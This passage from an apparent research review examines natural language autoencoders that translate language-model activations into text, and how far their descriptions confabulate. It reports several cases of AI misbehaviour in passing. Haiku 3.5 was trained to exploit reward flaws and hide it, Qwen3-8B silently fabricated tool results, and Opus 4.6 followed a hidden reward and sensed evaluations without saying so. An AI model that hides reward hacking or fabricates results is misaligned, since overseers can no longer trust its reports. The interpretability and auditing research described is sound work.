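They therefore added a warm start. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text cut off at random points and asked which features a language model would be thinking about as it predicted the next words. One snippet, about a purge at the Korean court in 1519, broke off at "Annals of the Jos". Claude's summary predicted the rest of "Joseon Dynasty", followed by an account of a cabinet meeting. The verbalizer learned to produce such summaries from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learned to rebuild the activation from the summary. This stage alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

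The next stage uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that score well. Each step has three parts:

1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation in a batch.
2. The reconstructor adjusts its weights slightly to rebuild the activations more accurately from these descriptions.
3. The verbalizer adjusts its weights to make the better-scoring descriptions more likely. A description's score is the negative logarithm of its reconstruction error.

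Suppose four descriptions of one activation lead to reconstruction errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The verbalizer becomes more likely to write descriptions like the one with the lowest error, even if another is truer.

The researchers also subtract a penalty, β·KL(V‖V₀), from the verbalizer's score. V is the probability distribution the verbalizer currently assigns to possible texts, and V₀ is the one it assigned after the warm start. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ more, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty keeps the writing fluent and close to its starting style.

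FVE then rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each gain takes more training than the last. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

Words stay close to their usual meanings mainly because of the warm start and the penalty. A verbalizer that swapped "law" and "sport" could reach the same reconstruction error, but it would have to move far from its starting point, which would incur the penalty. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even as the FVE increased.

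However, the warm start bases the descriptions on guesses, because Claude saw the snippets but not the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that their prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. If the guesses are consistently wrong, the reconstructor can still learn to rebuild activations from them. Other researchers have tested this by training NLAs from deliberately false descriptions.

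### One activation from start to finish

In an example that shows the whole cycle, Claude Opus 4.6 has read the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", but has not yet written the second.

1. The researchers record the activation h at the line break.
2. They insert h into the verbalizer's prompt in place of the placeholder.
3. The verbalizer writes five paragraphs. These describe a short comic verse about a carrot and predict that it will end with a rabbit. They also quote a header, "Foolish poetry!", and a line about wearing a white jacket, neither of which was in the prompt.
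4. The reconstructor reads the five paragraphs, and the affine map turns its last activation into a copy of h.
5. During training, the distance between h and the copy determines how both models change. Afterwards, researchers can read the paragraphs and use the distance as a check.

Opus 4.6 then ends the second line with "rabbit". The word does not appear in the first line, so the verbalizer cannot have copied it from there. But the verbalizer is a capable language model, and it could have guessed "rabbit" even if h revealed only that a line about a carrot ended in "grab it". The researchers acknowledge this limitation, which applies to any description that goes beyond the text.

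### Chalnev's version

Chalnev independently developed a very similar method and published early results in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Cycle consistency requires that translating something into another form and back return the original. Chalnev's decoder and encoder serve as the verbalizer and reconstructor, respectively. Both are lightly fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, and they work on activations from its middle layer.

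The main differences are in the training. In Chalnev's warm-up, the decoder learned from about 50,000 examples to answer questions about activations and predict nearby tokens, without using summaries. In the 4,000 reinforcement-learning steps that followed, the reward was the cosine similarity between the original activation and the copy. The penalty kept the text close to what the unmodified Qwen3-8B would write, whereas Anthropic's penalty preserves the style of the warm start.

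The average cosine reached about 0.8, which corresponds to an FVE of at most 0.6 if both vectors have length 1. The descriptions were still specific enough to identify the right activation from a pool of 1,000 95.7 per cent of the time. Chalnev rightly treats this retrieval result only as a check that the cycle works, because descriptions with consistently swapped labels would identify activations just as well.

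The descriptions tended to capture the general situation but get the details wrong. When a word problem had Alice giving apples to Bob, the decoder described Sarah giving away marbles. The descriptions also left out much of the information in the activations. For multiplications with two-digit answers, a linear probe on the activation identified the answer's first digit every time, but only 52 per cent of descriptions included that digit, and none gave the exact answer. Probes also outperformed the descriptions on all six classification tasks. The gap was small for recognising sports news (94.2 against 91.5 per cent, using the last token) and large for sentiment (88.5 against 72.5).

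Chalnev concluded that the training rewards text that puts the encoder into a state like the original one, whether or not the text describes that state. The decoder could recreate the state perfectly by reproducing the original prompt.

### Information in the descriptions

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* uses the term *text inversion* for a related problem, in which a model seems to read an activation but only paraphrases the text near it. Anthropic's verbalizers sometimes quote sentences from their input, but they cannot repeat all of it, because their descriptions are under 500 tokens and many of the training texts are longer.

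A description can achieve a high FVE largely by quoting the last few words of the source. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a variant whose verbalizer receives activations from 12 consecutive tokens. Its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA. The variant reached an FVE of about 0.8, while a reconstructor trained on just the last 12 tokens of the source, with no description, reached 0.64.

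Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tasks with known answers to test what the descriptions convey. One involves traits of a user, such as occupation, that the model could infer from the conversation. Another uses a list of multiple-choice questions in which a black square marks either all the right options or only wrong ones, and a grader has to tell from the description whether the marked options are right or wrong. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models, but some gains were small. On a classification task, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83 to 86 per cent.

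These results are good evidence that the descriptions carry more correct information as training goes on. They do not rule out text inversion, because a language model that read the original input would probably do well on every task. They also cast some doubt on FVE as a measure of quality, because the Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE of the three throughout but did best on four of the five tasks. However, differences between the target models make this comparison hard to interpret.

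A stricter test is whether descriptions contain information that the target cannot report even when it has the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tested how well Qwen3-8B could identify a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of the 32 ways of phrasing the question, it was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions than when it read the text itself, which simple copying cannot explain. In the same study, scores on the historical-period task and on a test of whether descriptions mention a plausible method for solving a mathematical problem rose over the first 100 training steps and then declined, while reconstruction kept improving. The verbalizer may have dropped useful information to make room for details that helped the reconstructor more.

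Naming a hidden word is another test that a verbalizer cannot pass by copying the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Verbalizers trained on the original models stated the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions, though they may sometimes have guessed it from the hints.

Anthropic's descriptions also agreed well with the features that sparse autoencoders found in the same activations. Because the features come from a separate method, it is unlikely that the descriptions replace topics wholesale with other topics. But features tend to represent broad concepts, so they can support a claim that a text is about Korean history without confirming which king it mentions.

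It is less clear how much reinforcement learning teaches the verbalizer about reading activations in general. The researchers fine-tuned verbalizers from different stages of training to answer questions about activations. All of them beat a model that started from plain Opus 4.6. But more reinforcement learning did not reliably help, and a model trained only to reproduce the preceding text was often about as good.

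### Paraphrases and private codes

A verbalizer and reconstructor could also communicate through details that a human reader would ignore, such as the order of the paragraphs or the choice between two synonyms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by altering the descriptions and measuring the change in FVE. Paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French, or shuffling their bullet points lowered FVE only slightly, and the loss did not grow during training. FVE fell much further when a model made the descriptions more coherent or condensed them to two or three sentences. The larger drop is weak evidence of a hidden code, since these edits also remove content, including claims that contradict one another.

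Denamganaï got a similar result with a publicly released NLA. Having another model reword a description did only 2.1 per cent as much damage as replacing it with a description of a different conversation. Denamganaï takes this to mean that the pair had not developed private conventions.

That conclusion is too broad, because the tests are evidence against a code in the wording but not against a code in the labels. Suppose an NLA has swapped "law" and "sport", and describes a court judgment as "a report on a football match". A paraphrase might be "an account of a soccer game", and a French translation would still be about football. The reconstructor would return the vector for law each time, so FVE would hardly change even though the original description was false. Paraphrasing preserves a description's meaning, so it cannot test whether that meaning is correct.

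### True and false claims

Readers can check many claims in an NLA's descriptions against the text the target was processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract such claims from descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations and judge whether the text supported them. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly constant throughout training.

The researchers sorted claims by how specific they were: claims about themes, such as that a text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty; claims that name an entity, such as King Jungjong; and claims about details, such as an exact quotation. The text supported claims about themes more often than claims about details. Most false claims were still related to the subject. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a real Korean chronicle that the text did not mention.

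Such errors could survive training. If an activation represents Korean court history but no particular chronicle, a description that names any Korean court chronicle gives the reconstructor roughly the information it needs. A vaguer description would be more accurate but might not lower the reconstruction error.

The researchers deleted claims one at a time to see which ones the reconstructor relies on. Deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text increased it more than deleting unrelated false claims. This is better evidence against swapped labels than the paraphrasing tests. If "sport" had come to stand for law, the false claim that a legal text was about sport would carry the information, so deleting it would increase the error.

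The pattern is too noisy to identify which individual claims are true. It may also partly reflect the difference between themes and details, since themes are more often true and probably help reconstruction more. Denamganaï found a similar weakness by using a reconstructor to choose between descriptions of an activation. The reconstructor selected the NLA's own description over one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative differed only in one false claim, it selected the original 60.2 per cent of the time (standard error 6.7 points), compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This figure is an average over only 35 conversations, and the test assumes that the original description was true.

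When the researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of a text, claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore advise looking for recurring themes and checking specific claims independently.

Training can also reward accuracy directly. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* used a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones during a short final stage of training, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. Using these rewards throughout training led the verbalizer to avoid errors mainly by writing vague descriptions.

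### Claims about what the model represents

The most useful descriptions are about things the text alone doesn't establish, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested. Researchers cannot look up the answer, so they have to check such claims indirectly.

The best confirmation of this kind came from a bug in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such conversations, NLA descriptions mentioned the language well before the model used it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, they suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

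In another case, a tool returned 492 as the answer to an arithmetic problem, but Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. A separate method, which traces how features influence one another, also showed that the model had computed the answer early and given it more weight than the tool's result.

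To study whether the model suspected it was being tested, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of its transcripts and counted a transcript as "aware" if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. They counted more than 5 per cent of transcripts as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports a rate of 26 per cent for a popular set of programming problems and less than 1 per cent for ordinary use of Anthropic's chatbot.

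The measure also changed as expected when the researchers intervened. It rose when they added a vector associated with being under test and fell when they subtracted it. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged, though several of the differences were within the noise. These results support the claim that the descriptions track something about testing, but they do not show how strongly the model suspects a test. The choice of 50 tokens is also arbitrary. On one evaluation, which gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model voiced suspicion.

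A final test used a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Part of its training data described a fictional Oxford study of those flaws. An automated investigator without access to the training data identified the hidden motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent of the time without one. Some of the NLA's descriptions mentioned the Oxford study, which did not appear in the NLA's own training texts.

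This result is encouraging for audits but less conclusive about individual activations. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the study. The activation may have contained only a hint of the study, with the rest drawn from the verbalizer's weights.

### Editing the description

If a description is written in ordinary English, changing it should change the rebuilt activation in a predictable way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on the couplet by replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese" throughout the description. The reconstructor then turned both versions into vectors, and the researchers added the difference between them to the target's activation at the line break:

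Δ = R(z_edited) − R(z_original)

h_new = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the push. When α was 0.5 or more, Opus 4.6 stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The intervention worked cleanly only about half the time. Some of the other completions were odd, such as a line about a mouse in the house of a cat.

The vector may simply have made the model more likely to say "mouse", but another experiment avoids this objection. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They edited the description of the activation at the end of that line to say that even numbers are penalised, and added the resulting vector there. This increased the share of odd answers more than a random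 vector did. The edit included neither "odd" nor any specific number, so the vector seems to have changed how the model represented the reward. However, small changes to the prompt alter the model's behaviour, and the effect does not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

These results are evidence against swapped labels, at least for the words involved. If the reconstructor had learned to use "mouse" for an unrelated idea, the edit would not have produced mice. But the results show how the reconstructor converts English into activations, not whether the original description was true.

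Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) built an earlier system, *HyperSteer*, by training a language model to turn a prompt, such as an instruction to use C++ syntax, into a vector that steers another model's output. However, the system never describes an activation. The prompts came from about 16,000 labels of sparse-autoencoder features. During training, the researchers added each vector to the target model's activations and trained the system to make the target more likely to write an example text with the desired property.

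| System | Where the text comes from | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's NLA | A verbalizer that starts from Claude's summaries | An accurate copy of the activation, in text close to the starting style |
| Chalnev's version | A decoder that starts from answering questions and predicting tokens | A copy with a high cosine, in text that the original Qwen3-8B might write |
| HyperSteer | A fixed set of prompts | A vector that makes the target write the desired text |

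HyperSteer generalised well to prompts outside its training data. On Gemma-2-9B, the larger of two target models, its best version scored 0.93 out of 2 on these prompts, compared with 1.09 for giving the target the instruction directly. The score combines ratings for following the steering prompt, answering the user's request and writing fluently. The best version takes both the steering prompt and the target's activations as input. A version that takes only the steering prompt, much as an NLA's reconstructor takes only text, scored 0.63.

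Sun and colleagues also tried training the prompt-only version to copy existing steering vectors, which is closer to what a reconstructor does. In a small test on Gemma-2-2B, this worked about as well as training on the target's output (0.375 against 0.340 on new prompts). These vectors were trained only to steer the model, so they need not resemble activations that the model produces by itself.

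HyperSteer has no verbalizer that could drift into a private code, and a swapped label would show up in the target's output. For example, if "C++" produced poetry, anyone could see the mistake. But a system can turn "mouse" into a working vector without describing any activation, so the couplet experiment might have succeeded even if the original activation had not represented a rabbit.

Replacing the whole activation is a stricter test than adding the difference between two rebuilt vectors, because errors common to both vectors cancel out in the difference. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced h with the activation rebuilt from the edited description, scaled to h's original length, Opus 4.6's behaviour did not change. On Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse", but only with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier researchers had found the model planning the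 rhyme.

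## Accurate reconstruction from false descriptions

Before reinforcement learning, both models in an NLA learn from summaries in which Claude guesses what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a snippet of text. In July 2026, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner reported that an NLA first trained on deliberately false summaries rebuilt activations almost as accurately as an ordinary one, although nearly everything it wrote was false.

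### Starting from falsehoods

Zhang and Turner used Anthropic's published code to train NLAs on activations from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They used 20,000 documents, while Anthropic used 100,000, and they think this is why their ordinary NLA reached an FVE of 0.70 instead of 0.75. They changed only the summaries between runs.

The researchers first tried useless additions. In one run, they ended every summary with a line adapted from the Roman senator Cato: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." They chose it because nobody would expect Qwen to hold this view. After supervised training, the verbalizer reliably added the sentence to its descriptions, but it stopped within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the run. Descriptions are limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation doesn't help the reconstructor, so the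 verbalizer scores better if it uses the space for words that vary.

In another run, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the substance of each summary, for example by comparing a list in the text to the city's merchant networks. This was harder to remove, but only 9 per cent of descriptions mentioned Carthage after 100 steps and 0.6 per cent after 200. At the end, 2 descriptions in 1,000 still mentioned the city, but without affection, and one of these was about a graduation profile from Carthage College.

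Reinforcement learning strips out text that doesn't help reconstruction, but a false statement can help if it varies with the activation. To test this, Zhang and Turner told Claude to work out the features as usual and then write nonsense that was related to them but entirely false. One snippet advertised a workshop on arpilleras, Latin American textile pictures. Claude wrote that arpilleras came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages, that the text had already listed exactly four materials, and that the final word, "wheat", closed an aside about Japanese pottery. The final word really was "wheat", and Claude almost always quoted the ending correctly despite being told to make every statement false.

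| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after supervised training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

To measure plausibility, Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and scored each claim against the text, giving partial credit and skipping claims it could not judge. By this measure, 99.3 per cent of what the false-start NLA wrote was still implausible at the end of training. Reinforcement learning made its descriptions very slightly more accurate and made the ordinary NLA's descriptions much less accurate.

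The gap in the first row probably exaggerates how much starting from false descriptions hurts reconstruction. Those figures appear to be for a reconstructor that reads Claude's own summaries. A later ordinary NLA, which used its verbalizer's descriptions instead, had an FVE of only 0.35 at the same stage.

Claude invented a new falsehood for each text instead of relabelling by a fixed rule, so the descriptions lost some information and the reconstructor did worse at first. Reinforcement learning then closed nearly all of the gap, because the verbalizer could settle on any wording that the reconstructor could use.

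### Why the false descriptions worked

One of the test texts recommends an exercise to do after using a training machine and breaks off mid-word, at "manual exer". The false-start NLA described a book about exercise for rehabilitation, mentioned combining upper-body and lower-body work, and quoted "exer" as the ending. The ordinary NLA described marketing for rehabilitation equipment for elderly people and also quoted "exer". Both descriptions got the theme roughly right and the ending right, but their details were mostly invented. A plausibility score of 0.7 per cent seems too low for descriptions like this, so the judge may have given too little credit for what they got right.

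Zhang and Turner suggest that the true parts of a false description may be enough to rebuild the activation. In earlier work, deleting the last paragraph of an NLA's description, which deals with the final token, ruined the reconstruction, while deleting the other paragraphs had little effect. Zhang and Turner trained an NLA that started from only the last paragraph of Claude's ordinary summaries, and it reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 steps.

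A quick follow-up run started from quotations of the last 64 tokens of each text. The reconstructor had an FVE of 0.81 when given the exact tokens, but the verbalizer was very bad at recovering them, and the two together had an FVE of 0.19. Reinforcement learning raised this to 0.67. The finished verbalizer wrote imitations of the source, such as an invented passage about low-carbohydrate cooking for a page of paleo diet recipes. The passage correctly ended in "macaron".

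| Starting text | Final FVE |
|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.70 |
| False summaries | 0.68 |
| Last paragraph of ordinary summaries | 0.67 |
| Quotations of the last 64 tokens | 0.67 |

The table shows that FVE is little help in telling which kind of description an NLA has learned to write. The table is weaker evidence that the final token accounts for most of the reconstruction accuracy, because the last paragraph of an ordinary summary also covers what the model predicts will come next, and reinforcement learning can add any other information that fits into 150 tokens.

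The other explanation is that the false claims themselves carry information. Claude's falsehoods were related to the texts, so a claim about Portuguese fishing villages reveals that the text is about a traditional craft. The falsehoods may also contain patterns that no reader would notice. In experiments on *subliminal learning*, a language model that favours a certain animal also favours certain numbers, and another model trained on those number preferences comes to favour the same animal. Similarly, Claude's falsehoods may depend on the text in a way that the reconstructor can learn to reverse.

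In Denamganaï's study, getting one detail of a description wrong barely affected the reconstruction. The reconstructed activation was typically about 22 degrees away from the original. Replacing the description with one from another conversation increased this error by about 24 degrees. Changing a single claim, such as "trademark" to "copyright", increased it by only 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. Scoring a verbalizer on reconstruction error therefore does almost nothing to favor the right detail over a similar wrong one.

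Researchers could test which of the two explanations is right by making two versions of each description from the finished false-start NLA, one with only the words correctly quoted from the text and the other with only the false claims. They would then train a new reconstructor on each version. If the quotations alone gave an FVE near 0.68 and the false claims gave almost nothing, the quotations would explain the accurate reconstruction.

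False claims might score well only because they reveal the topic. To check this, the researchers could group texts that share a topic and a final token, swap the false claims within each group, and train another reconstructor. A lower score would mean that the claims carry more specific information. They could also give the false claims to a frozen reconstructor trained only on true descriptions. If it did badly where one trained on the false claims did well, the information would be in a learned code and not in the ordinary meaning of the words. Zhang and Turner did not run these tests, and they worked with only one small model.

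### More useful and less accurate

The descriptions from Zhang and Turner's ordinary NLA became less accurate as its reconstructions improved. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied this in more detail in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They repeated the ordinary training, but not the false start, on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. They then used the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as three separate judges to rate the descriptions, showing each judge different material.

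- The *utility* judge reads only the description and answers questions about the source. These cover 12 kinds of classification, such as topic, sentiment and tense. The judge also picks the true continuation of the text from ten candidates and predicts whether the target model answered a request, refused it or asked for clarification.
- The *source-support* judge reads the description and the source text, splits the description into claims, and marks each as supported, contradicted or unsupported. The share that is contradicted or unsupported is called *assertion risk*. Predictions of later text and claims about hidden computation do not count.
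- The *writing* judge reads only the description and counts places where it is unclear, contradicts itself or repeats itself.

In one source text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. In the description of the activation, he is first Kristopher Ellis, then his last name is given as Scott Gellell and his full name as Tracy Ellzell. The source-support judge flags the invented names, and the writing judge the contradiction. But the description correctly indicates that the text gives someone's real name, and "Ellzell" ends like "Grizzell". This may be a small example of a false claim that varies with the text.

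A description can answer many questions correctly just by identifying the topic. Lek and colleagues therefore compared each one with the description of a closely related text that has a different answer. For "Alice lent Bob a book", the related text might be "Bob lent Alice a book", and the question is who lent the book. The score is

ln [p(correct answer | matching description) / p(correct answer | related text's description)]

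If the judge gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 with the matching description and 0.2 with the other, the score is ln 4, or about 1.4. A description that contains only the fact that someone lent a book scores zero.

Across the three models, this score rose from between 0.6 and 1.1 before reinforcement learning to between 1.2 and 2.4 within a few hundred steps. Most of the increase came from the mismatched descriptions, which made the judge more confident in the wrong answer. This is partly because, with two possible answers, a matching description can add at most ln 2 (about 0.69) to the score, while a mismatched one can add any amount. The descriptions did also become more informative about their own texts. The contribution of the matching descriptions, which is easier to interpret, is equivalent to raising the probability of the correct answer from 60–67 per cent to 68–82 per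 cent, where guessing gives 50.

They also became less reliable. Lek and colleagues combined assertion risk R and the number of writing defects D into an index,

I(t) = ½ [R(t)/R(0) + D(t)/D(0)]

which starts at 1 and rises as the descriptions get worse. Its correlation with FVE over the course of training was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that climb during the same training run will be strongly correlated. Lek and colleagues leave open whether better reconstruction has to bring more false claims. The index also depends heavily on writing quality. Assertion risk rose by at most 11 percentage points, or about a sixth of its starting value, while writing defects roughly doubled or more, so a good part of the index's rise comes from worse writing.

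The absolute figures are more troubling than the trend. Lek and colleagues also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Using only the descriptions, the judge picked the true continuation at least 96 per cent of the time, even though between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims in them were contradicted or unsupported.

### What squared error cannot reward

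Lek and colleagues also found a limit to what the usual reward can teach a verbalizer. Because an NLA scales the original activation h and the copy u to length 1, the squared error is 2 − 2 h·u. Several activations may receive the same description. Write μ for their mean. The reconstructor has to return the same copy for all of them, so its average loss is 2 − 2 μ·u. This is smallest when u points in the same direction as μ, where μ·u equals the length of μ. The best possible loss is therefore

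2 − 2‖μ‖

Only the length of the mean matters. The four equally common topics from the relabelling example show what this leaves out.

| Description | Possible activations | Mean | Best loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some text" | (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Cooking or sport" | (1, 0), (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Cooking or law" | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (½, ½) | 0.59 |
| "Cooking" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |

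"Cooking or sport" and "cooking or law" are equally informative, since each rules out half the topics. But "cooking or sport" scores no higher than an empty description because its two vectors cancel out, so a verbalizer gets no credit for a statement that is true but partial.

The result shows that squared error fails to reward some true information. It does not by itself explain confabulation, because it does not show that squared error rewards false claims. It is unclear how often this failure matters in practice, since a real model's activations have thousands of dimensions, and activations that share a description will rarely cancel exactly.

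### Rewarding a description for removing noise

To reward the missing information, Lek and colleagues changed the reconstructor's task. In their method, Flow-NLA, it receives the description together with a noisy copy of the activation,

x = a·h + b·ε

where ε is random noise and a² + b² = 1. It then has to work out which part of x is noise. A good description helps because it rules out activations that the noisy copy leaves possible.

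Suppose the topic is cooking, b is 0.6 times a, and the noisy copy, divided by a, is (0.55, 0.5). Without a description, cooking has a probability of 51 per cent and law 44 per cent. The best estimate of the activation is about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The description "cooking or sport", which received a reward of zero under the old scheme, rules out law and raises the probability of cooking to 96 per cent. The best estimate becomes (0.91, 0), and the error falls to less than 0.01.

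The amount of noise matters. If there is almost none, x already gives the activation away and the description is superfluous. If there is nothing but noise, the reconstructor can again do no better than the mean. Flow-NLA therefore adds up the errors over a wide range of noise levels:

Reward = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ

Here ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, and λ = ln(a²/b²) runs from −8, where x is nearly all noise, to 8, where it is nearly all activation. Up to a term that is the same for every description, this reward is a lower bound on the log-probability that the reconstructor assigns to the true activation. In the four-topic example, the reward for "cooking or sport" is about ln 2 higher than for an empty description, because it rules out half of the topics.

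The table compares the two methods on the same target models, at checkpoints chosen for their utility.

| Target model | Reward | Classification accuracy | Assertion risk | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Squared error | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Squared error | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
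| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Squared error | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness, although it was somewhat worse at predicting how Qwen and Apertus would respond to requests. Assertion risk stayed near or below its starting level instead of rising. This is an improvement, but at least six in ten claims were still unsupported or false. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward still favours whatever helps identify the activation, so a false claim is still rewarded if it distinguishes that activation from others.

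It is also uncertain how much of the improvement comes from the reward. Flow-NLA's reconstructor had different supervised training, and it scored descriptions with a running average of its recent weights, while the ordinary method uses the current weights. A fairer comparison would use the averaged weights in both methods.

### Does confabulation rise during training?

Anthropic's researchers found that the rate of false claims in their descriptions of Opus 4.6 stayed roughly constant. Zhang and Turner found a steep rise, from 79 to 92 per cent, and Lek and colleagues found a smaller one in all three of their models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that all its scores, including the accuracy of claims about the text, improved sharply over the first 100 steps.

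The studies differ in almost every way that could matter, including the target model, the author of the starting summaries, the training texts and the judge. Results for Qwen2.5-7B give some idea of how much the details of training contribute. With the same judge, the assertion risk was 92.6 per cent for Anthropic's released NLA for this model and 83.7 per cent for the replication by Lek and colleagues. This gap of 8.9 percentage points is almost as large as the biggest rise they saw during training.

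The mix of claims may also change. For Opus 4.6, the text supported 64 per cent of claims about themes but only 24 per cent of claims about details. If these rates stayed the same but the share of claims about details grew from 40 to 70 per cent, the overall rate of unsupported claims would rise from 52 to 64 per cent. Researchers could test this by having one judge grade claims from old and new checkpoints of the same NLA and reporting the results for each kind of claim separately.

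The evidence so far for a rise is fairly good for small open models, because two groups using different judges found one. For a model as large as Opus 4.6, the only measurement is Anthropic's own. None of these studies found that reinforcement learning on reconstruction alone makes most claims true. Such training would be expected to do so if accurate reconstruction required accurate descriptions.

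### False of the text, true of the model

All these figures come from judges who compare the descriptions with the text, but the descriptions are supposed to be about the activation. A network can represent something that the text doesn't say, or represent the text wrongly, and the judges would then count a correct description as false.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) sometimes correctly describes information that is in a model's activations but not in the text the model read. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took models trained to conceal a secret word and subtracted the original models' activations from theirs. For most of these models, the NLA's description of the difference revealed the word. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, researchers added a vector for one of 58 concepts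 to Qwen3-8B's activations while it read web pages unrelated to the concept. The NLAs got better at naming the concept for most of their training, although a judge who saw only the web page would have marked every correct answer as invented.

The same study gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks it could not complete, such as looking up a record with a broken tool. The model sometimes made up a result without saying so. Some descriptions of its activations in these cases contained phrases such as "mock license records". These descriptions contradict the transcript, which presents the record as real, but they seem to be right about the model. Descriptions of honest transcripts gave a false alarm only about 1 per cent of the time.

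This objection does not work for the false-start NLA, however. Zhang and Turner's two NLAs describe the same activations of the same model and rebuild them almost equally well. For the exercise text, the false-start NLA describes a book and the ordinary NLA describes marketing. If the claim about the book were right about Qwen, the ordinary NLA's claim would be wrong, and a false description would still have scored highly. The activation might represent both as competing guesses, but neither description mentions competing guesses. The false-start NLA's claims could also be true of Qwen only by a remarkable coincidence, because they derive from statements that Claude deliberately made false without seeing the activations.

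The objection has some merit for ordinary NLAs. Lek and colleagues partly allow for it by leaving out predictions and claims about hidden computation. But a claim that looks like an error about the text can still be a useful clue about the model, as when descriptions of Opus 4.6 treated an English-speaking user as Russian. Their figures probably overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the model, though nobody knows by how much. In many cases, one could check by asking the model. If Qwen represented the singer's name as Tracy Ellzell, it should tend to give that name when asked. If it answers "Di'Jonn Grizzell", the description is probably wrong, although a later layer might have corrected the mistake.

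A claim can also pass a check against the text but be false of the activation because, as Denamganaï points out, an activation need not encode every detail of its input. Even if the activation does encode a detail, the network may not depend on it. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found 15 features in GPT-2 that respond selectively to particular names in a task that requires choosing between two people. With all 15 removed, the model still preferred the right name on 98 per cent of the test prompts. A description that mentioned the name would pass a check against the text without identifying anything the network depended on.

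Denamganaï separates claims that can be checked against the conversation from claims that can be checked only against the activation or the whole computation. Anyone who has the conversation can check the first kind without an NLA, so an NLA is most useful for the second. Accuracy on the first kind is a reasonable guide to accuracy on the second if errors in both have the same cause, and here the same reward shapes every claim. It is only a guide, however, and tests of claims that go beyond the text have had mixed results.

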